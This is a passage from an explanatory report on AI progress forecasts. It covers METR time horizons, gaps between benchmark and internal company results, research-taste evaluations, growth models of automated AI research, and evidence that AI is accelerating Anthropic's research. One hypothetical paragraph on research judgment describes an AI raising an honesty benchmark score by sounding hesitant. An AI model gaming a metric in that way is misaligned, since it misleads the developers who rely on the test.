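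Ge and colleagues also give a reason to expect a slowdown. In their model, ability is the product of several technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve. If three technologies are improving exponentially at the same rate, their growth rates add up. When the first levels off, growth continues at two thirds of the combined rate, then at one third, and then stops unless someone invents a fourth. Applied to METR's data, the model has ordinary language-model training levelling off from November 2024 and reasoning training from June 2026. On this view, a forecaster who extends the exponential is assuming that new breakthroughs will keep arriving in time to replace the technologies that level off. Ge and colleagues don't claim that this assumption is false. They present their analysis as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, not as a forecast.

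The simple S-curve failed quickly. It put the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling, in mid-2025. The best systems then had horizons of just under two hours on METR's original tasks, which implies a ceiling below four hours. Opus 4.6 appeared in February 2026, the same month as the analysis, and even the lower end of the interval for its horizon was above five hours. The model of several technologies is harder to refute, because a new breakthrough can always postpone the plateau. But that model has progress slowing from June, and the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November 2026 shows no sign of a slowdown.

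Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, accepts that the growth must eventually level off but argues that knowing this isn't useful without a date. For years, official forecasters predicted that solar power's growth was about to flatten, and it didn't. United Nations demographers repeatedly made the same mistake about falling birth rates. Airspeed records did level off after several generations of engines, but engineers could have calculated the limit of the last generation. Alexander concludes that anyone who predicts an early plateau in AI should either explain what will cause it or accept the T/(T + t) rule of thumb for how long an unexplained trend will last.

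Under that rule, the recent trend is less likely to last than the long one, which had a 78% chance of lasting two more years. The faster growth began with the first reasoning systems in September 2024 and has lasted a little over two years, so it has about a 69% chance of lasting one more year and a 52% chance of lasting two. A forecaster can therefore expect the horizon to keep doubling until 2029 and still doubt that it will double every 3.6 months.

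*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, expects growth in horizons to return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027. It notes that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning. Developers could increase the compute for reinforcement learning very quickly because it started as a small part of their budgets. For example, if total training compute grows fourfold in a year while the share for reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 50%, reinforcement learning gets 40 times as much compute. If the total grows fourfold again the next year, reinforcement learning can get at most eight times as much, even if it takes the whole budget. The post's prediction could be checked against developers' spending, unlike one from an S-curve fitted to the horizons alone, but developers publish very little about how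 they divide their compute.

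## Do benchmark trends carry over to real work and to tasks AI cannot yet do?

The time-horizon forecasts so far concern self-contained tasks that a program can score, but the newsletter Understanding AI points out that much human work is different. OpenAI and Google have published data on how their AI agents handle the companies' internal tasks, and the agents do much worse on them than benchmarks suggest.

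### How long are the tasks that agents finish inside AI companies?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers work that the company's researchers handed to coding agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share that agents finished without anyone stepping in:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
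| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks changed over this period, so some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Results also vary by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

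Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes OpenAI data from earlier in 2026, in which more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Counting only unaided successes would have cut the success rate for these tasks by more than half. But an intervention may only be an answer to a question that a human colleague would also have asked.

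This helps explain why the same company can sound much more optimistic. In September, an earlier instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern". It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows human help and sets no success rate.

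The table contains enough information for a rough time horizon. In METR's formula, the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) equal (t/h)^β. In October, they were 54/46, or 1.17, for the shorter tasks and 65/35, or 1.86, for the longer ones. Doubling the length therefore multiplied the odds by 1.58, so 2^β = 1.58 and β is 0.66. If the shorter tasks typically take 2.8 hours, h is about 2.2 hours. The same steps give the other figures:

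| Rough estimate from OpenAI's data | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew somewhat more slowly than on METR's tasks, where it has been doubling about every 3.6 months. The 80% horizon hardly grew, but that estimate is much less certain. Neither group of tasks had a success rate near 80%, so the estimate assumes that the curve keeps its shape for tasks lasting only a few minutes.

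Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI is automating some components of the work, but people remain involved.

### Are benchmark forecasts too high by a factor of 33?

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the company data with benchmark predictions for the same models. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's, which Naam takes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving.

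Naam estimated the benchmark side of this comparison indirectly, by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons. For the best model available on 1 September, the conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The OpenAI figure is close to the rough estimate of 16 minutes above. If the ratio of 33 is also based on the 12-minute horizon, the benchmark-based horizon for OpenAI's own model is about 6.6 hours. The ratio of 133 is larger because it compares OpenAI's internal results with the best model from any company.

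Even the ratio of 33 is hard to interpret, because METR and OpenAI measure working time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's figures refer to the time its own researchers would need. Kwa and colleagues found that newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's maintainers to fix the same problems. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes might therefore take a newcomer between 1 and 3.6 hours, which is the length METR would record. This difference alone could reduce the ratio from 33 to somewhere between 2 and 7.

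An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as unclear instructions or an idea that cannot work. Critics have raised the problem of impossible tasks with Naam. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a β of 0.86, as in the earlier example, this reduces the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length, while the 50% horizon falls by only a third. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

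Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with task length between two and 30 minutes, which may also exaggerate the gap. If the same is true of OpenAI's own tasks, a model with a 12-minute horizon may be only slightly weaker than one with a 30-minute horizon.

The gap may be larger than it looks for two other reasons. Researchers presumably delegate the tasks they expect agents to manage, so the company figures leave out much of the hardest work. METR's horizons may also be too short, since ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises them by 28 to 47%.

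These corrections overlap, so they shouldn't be multiplied together. There is still a gap, though it is probably well below 33. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original set.

Forecasters most need to know whether the gap is growing. A constant factor of 33 is five doublings, which would delay any milestone by 18 months at the recent benchmark rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts, which would make the delay longer every year. Extending the rough 50% estimate from OpenAI's data gives a horizon of one working month in spring 2029, compared with between March 2027 and early 2028 on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon would reach a month around 2041, but that date deserves little weight because it depends on the difference between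 13 and 16 minutes.

### Research judgment

Time horizons vary widely between kinds of work. In January, METR (2026) noted that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no relationship between the price of a job and a model's chance of success. Price should roughly track working time, so length may not be what makes those jobs hard for AI.

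For automating AI research, the most important of these differences is between work that a program can check and work that requires judgment. Reinforcement learning, which has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

Kinniment and colleagues tested models' judgment in METR's November 2026 update. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them but found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR rates the evaluation designs of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. A borderline rating apparently doesn't mean that METR's staff would use the design.

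METR (2026) saw a similar weakness in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before release. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

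Another test from the same autumn seems to suggest the opposite. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments so that differences in coding skill would not affect the result. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts. Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task, so a result that took the best expert 230 hours of chip time would take Opus 5.5 about 100. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

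Both findings can be true because research taste includes choosing a direction, selecting experiments and learning from them, and TasteVal mainly tests the last two. The model receives a problem, and each experiment gives it evidence about what to try next. Someone designing an evaluation must first decide what is worth measuring, and no quick experiment can settle that.

Suppose a company wants to make its models more honest and already has a test for honesty. An AI that is good at selecting experiments might find the most efficient way to raise the score. It takes a different kind of judgment to notice that models can score higher by sounding hesitant, and that the company needs a different test. An AI could be better than any human expert at selecting experiments and still be poor at noticing such flaws.

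TasteVal also measures how much compute a researcher uses, not how original the ideas are. A model that thinks carefully about every earlier result before running another experiment could beat others on efficiency even if its ideas were quite ordinary. Its efficiency would still be valuable. If experiment compute limits AI research, getting 2.3 times as much from each chip partly makes up for the shortage.

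Interviews with OpenAI researchers, reported by The Rundown AI, suggest that the limits of what AI can do are shifting. The researchers criticised agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that they would stay better than AI at coming up with ideas.

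Research judgment and evaluation design have little trend data to extrapolate yet. TasteVal has less than a year of measurements and covers one part of research judgment. Evaluation design has two verbal ratings, made a year apart. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Can extrapolation predict abilities that AI doesn't have yet?

Erdil rejects extrapolation for tasks that AI can't do at all, arguing that forecasters who rely on it tend to imagine future AI as a better version of current AI and have repeatedly been wrong.

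In 2013, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne reasoned that computers could only do tasks for which a programmer could write down the rules. Deep learning, in which a network learns from examples, soon made writing down the rules unnecessary. Economists then described AI as a technology for making predictions because the leading systems of the 2010s did that, but later systems could write text and generate images.

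Erdil's clearest example is a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016, listing what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, so even someone who carefully extended every trend in it would have missed some of the most important things AI did by 2025.

Extrapolation can also fail because success rates stay close to zero for years and then rise quickly. In the example below, the time horizon grows eightfold a year, and METR's formula (again with β = 0.86) gives the chance of success on a 160-hour task.

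| Year | 50% time horizon | Success on a 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 minutes | 0.3% |
| 1 | 80 minutes | 1.6% |
| 2 | 10.7 hours | 9% |
| 3 | 85 hours | 37% |
| 4 | 683 hours | 78% |

In year 1, a straight line through the first two success rates would predict that the chance of success reaches 50% in about 36 years, but it actually takes a little over two. The horizon gives a much better forecast than the success rate because it uses results on short tasks to predict results on long ones.

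This qualifies Erdil's argument. Extrapolation can predict success at tasks AI has never completed, as long as they are longer versions of tasks it can already do. It is much less useful for predicting when AI will gain a different kind of ability. For example, a 2016 chart of progress in recognising photographs would not have shown when AI would learn to program.

### Reasoning from the human brain

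Erdil's alternative is to ask what resources a task requires. The human brain already does these tasks, so a neural network with the following resources should be able to do them too:

| Resource | Amount that should be enough | Available by 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to run the network | 10¹⁵ calculations a second | yes |
| Compute to train it | 10²⁴ calculations | yes |
| Training data | as much as a person takes in while learning | for most tasks |
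| Learning algorithm | much smaller than 100 megabytes, and discoverable with far fewer than 10⁴⁵ calculations | no |

The second row multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ calculations a second by the billion seconds in about 30 years of life. The limit on the algorithm's size comes from the size of the human genome. The 10⁴⁵ figure is a physical upper limit on the useful computation that could have taken place during evolution, which found the brain's algorithm by trial and error.

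Only the algorithm is missing, so Erdil estimates how long developers will take to find one at least as good as the brain's. Erdil assumes that each tenfold increase in the total compute used has the same chance of leading to success. If that total was 10³⁰ calculations in 2025, 15 tenfold increases remained before it reached 10⁴⁵. Erdil expected three of them by 2030. The chance of success by then is therefore 3/15, or 20%, which Erdil halves to 10% in case the model is wrong.

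Erdil thinks the true probability is significantly higher than 10%. Developers can make up for a worse algorithm by spending more on training and running the model. They can also spread the cost of one training run over every copy, whereas each human brain has to learn for itself.

The 20% estimate depends on uncertain assumptions. Erdil puts the compute spent by 2025 anywhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ calculations, and starting from the lower figure reduces the estimate to 16%. If 10⁴⁰ calculations were certain to be enough, it would rise to 30%. There is also no evidence that each tenfold increase in compute is equally likely to succeed. The brain shows that a good enough algorithm exists, but we can't infer from this how long people will need to find one. Unlike evolution, human researchers reason about why a method failed and borrow ideas from other fields, so the compute they have used may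 be a poor measure of how close they are.

The method may be better at predicting the order in which abilities arrive. Erdil expected AI to match people first where it has plenty of data and where human brains don't have an especially efficient algorithm. Evolution had far longer to refine sight and movement than scientific reasoning, so Erdil expected science to be easier to automate than its difficulty for people suggests. The long horizons in mathematics, the two-minute horizon for making coffee, and OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematical results from an internal model all fit this prediction. Research judgment is harder to predict with this method because it is a form of scientific reasoning, which should make it easier for AI, but there is little data on which research decisions turned out well.

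## How are growth models and measured trends combined in one forecast?

Forecasters who combine the two approaches take the starting point and the current speed of progress from measurements and use a growth model to calculate how that speed will change.

In an interview on episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland argues that companies can't keep expanding their research staff and chip supply at present rates into the 2030s. Progress should then slow unless AI has taken over much of the research.

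Lifland therefore plots the time horizon against effective compute instead of calendar date. When effective compute grows more slowly, the horizon takes longer to double, as in the earlier forecasts for the month-long project. The forecast uses measurements to relate effective compute to ability, and the growth model to project how fast effective compute will grow.

### From the human brain to benchmarks

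A combined forecast also needs a threshold, usually the effective compute at which AI could do some large share of human work. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated this amount from the computation needed to train a neural network comparable to the human brain. Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model also based its threshold on the brain, but included the effect of AI speeding up its own development along the way.

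Davidson's model divides AI research, on both software and chips, into many tasks. AI can do a task once effective compute passes a certain level. As AI takes over tasks, research effort grows, and an idea production function turns that effort into better software. Better software raises effective compute, so AI can take over more tasks.

How quickly AI goes from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them depends heavily on how much more effective compute it needs to do them all. If it needs 10,000 times as much and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the transition takes four years. If partly automated research raises that growth to 30-fold a year after the first hundredfold increase, the transition takes about 3.4 years. Progress in Davidson's model is continuous but very fast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted about three years from AI that can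 do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do them all, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

The brain gives only a rough idea of how much compute AI needs. Once METR had published its time horizons, forecasters could estimate the requirement from the performance of real AI systems instead. (Epoch AI's GATE, a model of the wider economy, still uses the brain.)

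### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, published the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model has three stages, in which AI first automates coding, then automates research taste, and then improves itself without human help.

The coding stage ends with an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The model uses METR's time-horizon data only to estimate when one will arrive. The group converts the trend in 80% time horizons from dates to effective compute and extends it. The forecasters then judge how long a horizon an automated coder would need, and use the extended trend to find the effective compute required.

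Before that point, an S-curve gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The forecasters set the curve to match today's estimated uplift and to reach 100% at the automated coder. As the share rises, the company gets more coding done, but the tasks that still need people limit the gain, as in the 100-hour project example.

A shortage of experiment compute also slows research. In the model, coding labour and experiment compute are slight complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. Lifland recalls that even unlimited coding labour would make research only about 15 times as fast.

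Better research taste can raise this limit, because research effort in the model is proportional to taste. The model rates AI's taste on a human scale, where a researcher in the top 0.1% gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as a median one. AI moves up the scale as effective compute grows. The taste stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and can do all the research itself.

In the self-improvement stage, the main question is the same as in the standard growth model: does better software add to research effort faster than ideas get harder to find? Let M be the number of times research taste doubles when software efficiency, A, doubles. If taste is the only thing that improves, research effort is proportional to A^M. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

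A^(M−β),

so progress accelerates if M is greater than β.

With Lifland's median values, M is about 79% of β. Each doubling of taste requires 2.4 times as much research as the one before, but the AI researchers are only twice as effective, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, M is greater than β and progress accelerates.

In the model, companies can also add chips, so AI can become superintelligent (much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) even when M is below β. In the median simulation, this happens about five years after coding is automated.

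### How much of the forecast is judgment?

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and only some of them have much support from data. These are among the most important inputs:

| Input | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Current time horizon and its recent growth | METR's measurements |
| How quickly ideas get harder to find (β) | software progress since the early 2010s |
| Difference in taste between median and top researchers | mostly surveys |
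| How quickly AI's taste improves | how quickly AI passed through the human range in other fields |
| Time horizon that an automated coder needs | judgment |
| How much easier each doubling of the horizon gets | judgment, with some weight on past data |

Judgments of the time horizon needed for an automated coder vary widely. Kokotajlo has wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether the horizon would have to reach 100 years. The difference is about ten doublings, which would take about three years at the recent pace of 110 days per doubling.

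Forecasters also adjust the model's results. Lifland added about a year and a half to the model's median date for automated coding to allow for data shortages and unknown mistakes. But he raised the chance that superintelligence would follow within three years from 43% to 60%, partly because the model leaves out automated chip research and production. Three months after publishing the model, the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts earlier.

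The last input in the table, d, has an especially large effect. Each doubling of the time horizon takes d times as many tenfold increases in effective compute as the doubling before it. If d is 1, the horizon grows exponentially with the number of tenfold increases. If d is below 1, the increases needed for all future doublings add up to a finite total, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute.

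The table shows the effect for an AI that starts with a one-hour horizon, if the first doubling takes four months and effective compute keeps growing at a steady rate.

| d | Months to a horizon of six working months | Months to about 500 working years | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 80 | never |
| 0.99 | 38 | 73 | 400 |
| 0.92 | 28 | 41 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

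The effect of one judgment on the forecast can depend on another. Requiring an automated coder to have a horizon of 500 years rather than six months hardly changes the forecast when d is 0.7, but changes it by more than three years when d is 1.

Thomas Kwa reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) that changing the parameter d alone could move the AI Futures Model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa was the first author of METR's original paper on time horizons, but he thinks the measure is too poorly defined to determine d. Existing measurements can't determine it because several curves fit them about equally well.

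### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

A dispute over an earlier model had already raised this problem. In April 2025, the same group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people at every cognitive task by the end of 2027. An accompanying model forecast the arrival date of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any coding task as well as a company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply.

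The simpler version of that model started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes that doubled in 4.5 months. Before allowing for AI's help with research, it gave a 45% probability to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, 45% to exponential growth and 10% to slower growth. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist writing as titotal objected to the choice of curve, its insensitivity to data and the lack of testing against the past.

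On the accelerating curve, the doubling times add up to 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, after which the horizon is infinite. The starting horizon doesn't appear in this calculation, so an AI with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one with a horizon of 15 minutes. When a Reddit user ran the full model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

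titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 results. Each had three adjustable parameters, and they fitted almost equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With six different curves, titotal got dates for superhuman coding that ranged from less than a year away to never. titotal endorsed none of them. The purpose was to show how little the data ruled out.

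Running the model backwards produced another inconsistency. It implied that in 2022, AI tools slowed AI research to about 0.6 times the speed it would have had without them. But one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools made progress 3 to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

### What the forecasters conceded

The group answered in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The implausible figure for 2022 turned out to come from a bug. The model assumed that AI multiplied the speed of research by 1.1 at the time and would multiply it by 8.5 once there was a superhuman coder. Halfway between them, the code used the geometric mean of the two factors:

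√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06.

Lifland had meant to average only the extra speed, above the 1 that stands for research without AI:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87.

Correcting this delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections that titotal and another critic prompted, along with a few smaller ones, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

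The group also admitted that its case for the accelerating curve had been underdeveloped, and that a graph it had shared widely as the scenario's forecast did not come from the model. It considered revisions of this size normal in such a young field, and noted that correcting some inputs to Davidson's model had moved that model's median date from about 2040 to about 2030.

The group was less willing to concede on the starting horizon. If doublings get easier as AI improves, an AI with a much shorter horizon should start with a longer doubling time. An AI with a horizon of about one second, ten doublings below 15 minutes, should take 4.5/0.9¹⁰ ≈ 13 months for its first doubling. The curve then reaches infinity after 129 months instead of 45.

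This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't make the forecast depend any more on the measured horizon. The date when the horizon becomes infinite still depends only on the current doubling time and d. In the original model, d was a round number that Lifland chose because it seemed reasonable.

Lifland told AXRP that he has since become more confident that d is below 1 and now puts the probability at 90%. One argument for this is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches.

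An infinite horizon means only that AI can do any task people can do, however long it takes them. For example, programmers who worked 100 times as fast as their colleagues could make 100 attempts at a task in the time their colleagues needed for one. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and they could recognise a correct solution, they would succeed 87% of the time. Their horizon would be infinite if the chance per attempt never fell much below 2% on longer tasks.

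Lifland also argues that going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks requires a lot of unrelated knowledge, while going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires slightly better planning and error correction, which help with every long task. titotal doubts that this applies to language models, because they learn from examples, and there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

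The argument from infinite horizons is a good reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth eventually, but not to expect it soon, because the horizon could double at a steady pace until AI was close to beating people at everything. To estimate d, Lifland compared how hard different jumps in task length seemed, without first working out what the answers would imply. Comparing the jump from one hour to four hours with the jump from one week to four weeks gave a d of 0.93, and comparing the jump in weeks with the jump from one year to four years gave 0.7. The *Response* presents these estimates as weak evidence, and the AI Futures Model uses a median of 0.92.

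Another error had a larger effect than the bug. The AI 2027 model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software progress would stay twice as fast, even though ideas get harder to find. When the group compared the two models at their median settings, the AI Futures Model predicted the superhuman coder five years later than the AI 2027 model did. About two of those years came from assuming a smaller boost from AI before coding is fully automated. About two more came from assuming slower growth in chips and staff and from counting experiment compute as an input. New time-horizon measurements accounted for only about seven months.

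*Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to different views on how closely a forecasting model should match past data, and considers titotal too strict in several places. The group's general defence is that people have to plan for AI anyway, and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. titotal prefers plans that work whatever happens.

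The group's defence is a fair reason to build such models. The models show which assumptions matter, and in this case they also helped critics find mistakes. But if changing one judgment can move a forecast's date by two decades, the forecast is weak evidence for any particular year.

### A model without time horizons

Kwa's note for METR tries to avoid the problem by leaving out time horizons altogether. Kwa starts instead from an estimate of how much AI research is already automated. The model has eight parameters and two main equations:

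dA/dt = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ · A^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (H/(C·A))^v).

A is again software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers and C is compute, so C·A is effective compute. The variable f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and H is the effective compute at which f reaches one half. The parameter v measures how quickly automation increases as AI improves, and α and ζ are the elasticities of labour and compute.

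The term L/(1−f) is effective labour. Kwa assumes that AI does its share of the tasks too quickly to cause delays, so people can concentrate on the rest. If AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people as before. If AI does 99%, each remaining task gets 100 times as many. Raising automation from 50% to 99% therefore multiplies effective labour by 50.

Research output rises much less. With α at 0.25, which is within Kwa's range, it increases by a factor of

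50^0.25 ≈ 2.7.

Extra compute is more valuable in this model. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Four years at that rate would multiply compute by 46, about as much as automation multiplies effective labour. With ζ at 0.65, the extra compute would raise research output 12-fold.

Ideas also get harder to find as software improves. If software becomes 1,000 times as efficient and β is 0.65, research output has to rise 1,000^0.65 ≈ 89-fold to keep software improving at the same percentage rate. In Kwa's simulations, software improves very quickly, but its growth is slower than exponential.

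A rough version of the forecast needs only the second equation, which can be rewritten as

f/(1−f) = (C·A/H)^v.

Kwa assumes that AI automated between 25% and 50% of AI research in January 2026, an uplift of 1.33 to 2, and that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2. At the midpoints of the automation and 1/v ranges, 99% automation requires effective compute to grow by a factor of (99/0.6)^2.85, or about two million. Kwa estimates that software was improving fivefold a year, which combined with the growth in compute makes effective compute grow 13-fold a year. At that pace, AI research would reach 99% automation after 5.7 years, in autumn 2031.

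The full model also assumes that research speeds up as AI takes over tasks, that new ideas become harder to find, and that staff and compute grow more slowly after 2029. Its median date for 99% automation is 2032. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035.

Most of the simplifications in Kwa's model are deliberately conservative. The model assumes that AI never automates the last few tasks, that extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another, and that time horizons don't accelerate. It also doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so it can't represent a burst of progress from superhuman taste. One simplification works in the other direction, by making labour and compute somewhat better substitutes than they are in the AI Futures Model.

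### How robust is the simpler model?

Kwa tested the model by changing one parameter at a time while still drawing the others at random. The date depends most on β and v. If β is 0.9, near the top of its range, the median date moves to 2034. Changing v alone moves the median past 2036 only if effective compute must grow more than 37-fold to raise automation from 50% to 73%. Labour's share of research hardly affects the date, because effective labour and compute both grow quickly.

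Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. This conclusion goes further than the simulations, because an AI that does 99% of research tasks isn't necessarily a superhuman researcher. The remaining 1% might include deciding what to study, and METR's tests of evaluation design suggest that AI is still weak at that kind of decision.

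The simpler model also depends on guesses about the present. Epoch AI's 80% range for growth in software efficiency is twofold to fiftyfold a year. If nothing else changed, using those figures in the rough calculation would give dates from about the start of 2029 to late 2034. That range is narrower than 2028 to 2049, but still wide given that only one input varies. Kwa describes the inputs as educated guesses and doesn't put much weight on the exact date.

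Ideally, forecasters would check the model against earlier years. Kwa thinks this probably isn't feasible, because the model mainly describes automation and AI automated very little research before 2025.

Better measurements of the present could improve it, however. Randomised trials of how much AI speeds up researchers would give an estimate of f, and repeating them as AI improved would give an estimate of v. But these trials have become hard to run. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, who worked at METR when he interviewed Lifland, said that METR could no longer really measure uplift because nobody wanted to give up using AI.

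## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research, at least at one leading company. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which let METR examine its internal records between August and October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current increase. Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the published version, so outsiders can't fully check either conclusion.

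### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR, which took no payment, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI usage.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025. The data included unreleased Anthropic models, which METR could date by when most employees got access to them.

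| Estimate | Recent pace relative to earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it allows only for errors in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and different assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

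METR's overall judgment therefore relies partly on other evidence, most of which is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's team was not unanimous.

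METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic employees disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

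Anthropic's own figures are similar. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

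### How much faster must researchers be working?

If AI doubles the pace of overall progress, it must be speeding up researchers much more than twofold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple growth model to estimate how much more. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The first step is to separate software from hardware. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and software efficiency. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth, and training compute is still growing at its old pace. If software now improves s times as fast as before, total progress doubles when

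½ + ½·s = 2,

which gives s = 3. If software used to contribute two thirds of the growth, s is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The second step separates researchers from the computing power they use for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so each has an elasticity of 0.5. Doubling labour then speeds up software progress by a factor of √2. Doubling the speed of software progress takes 2² = 4 times as much labour, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times as much. The table shows how this result changes with the elasticity.

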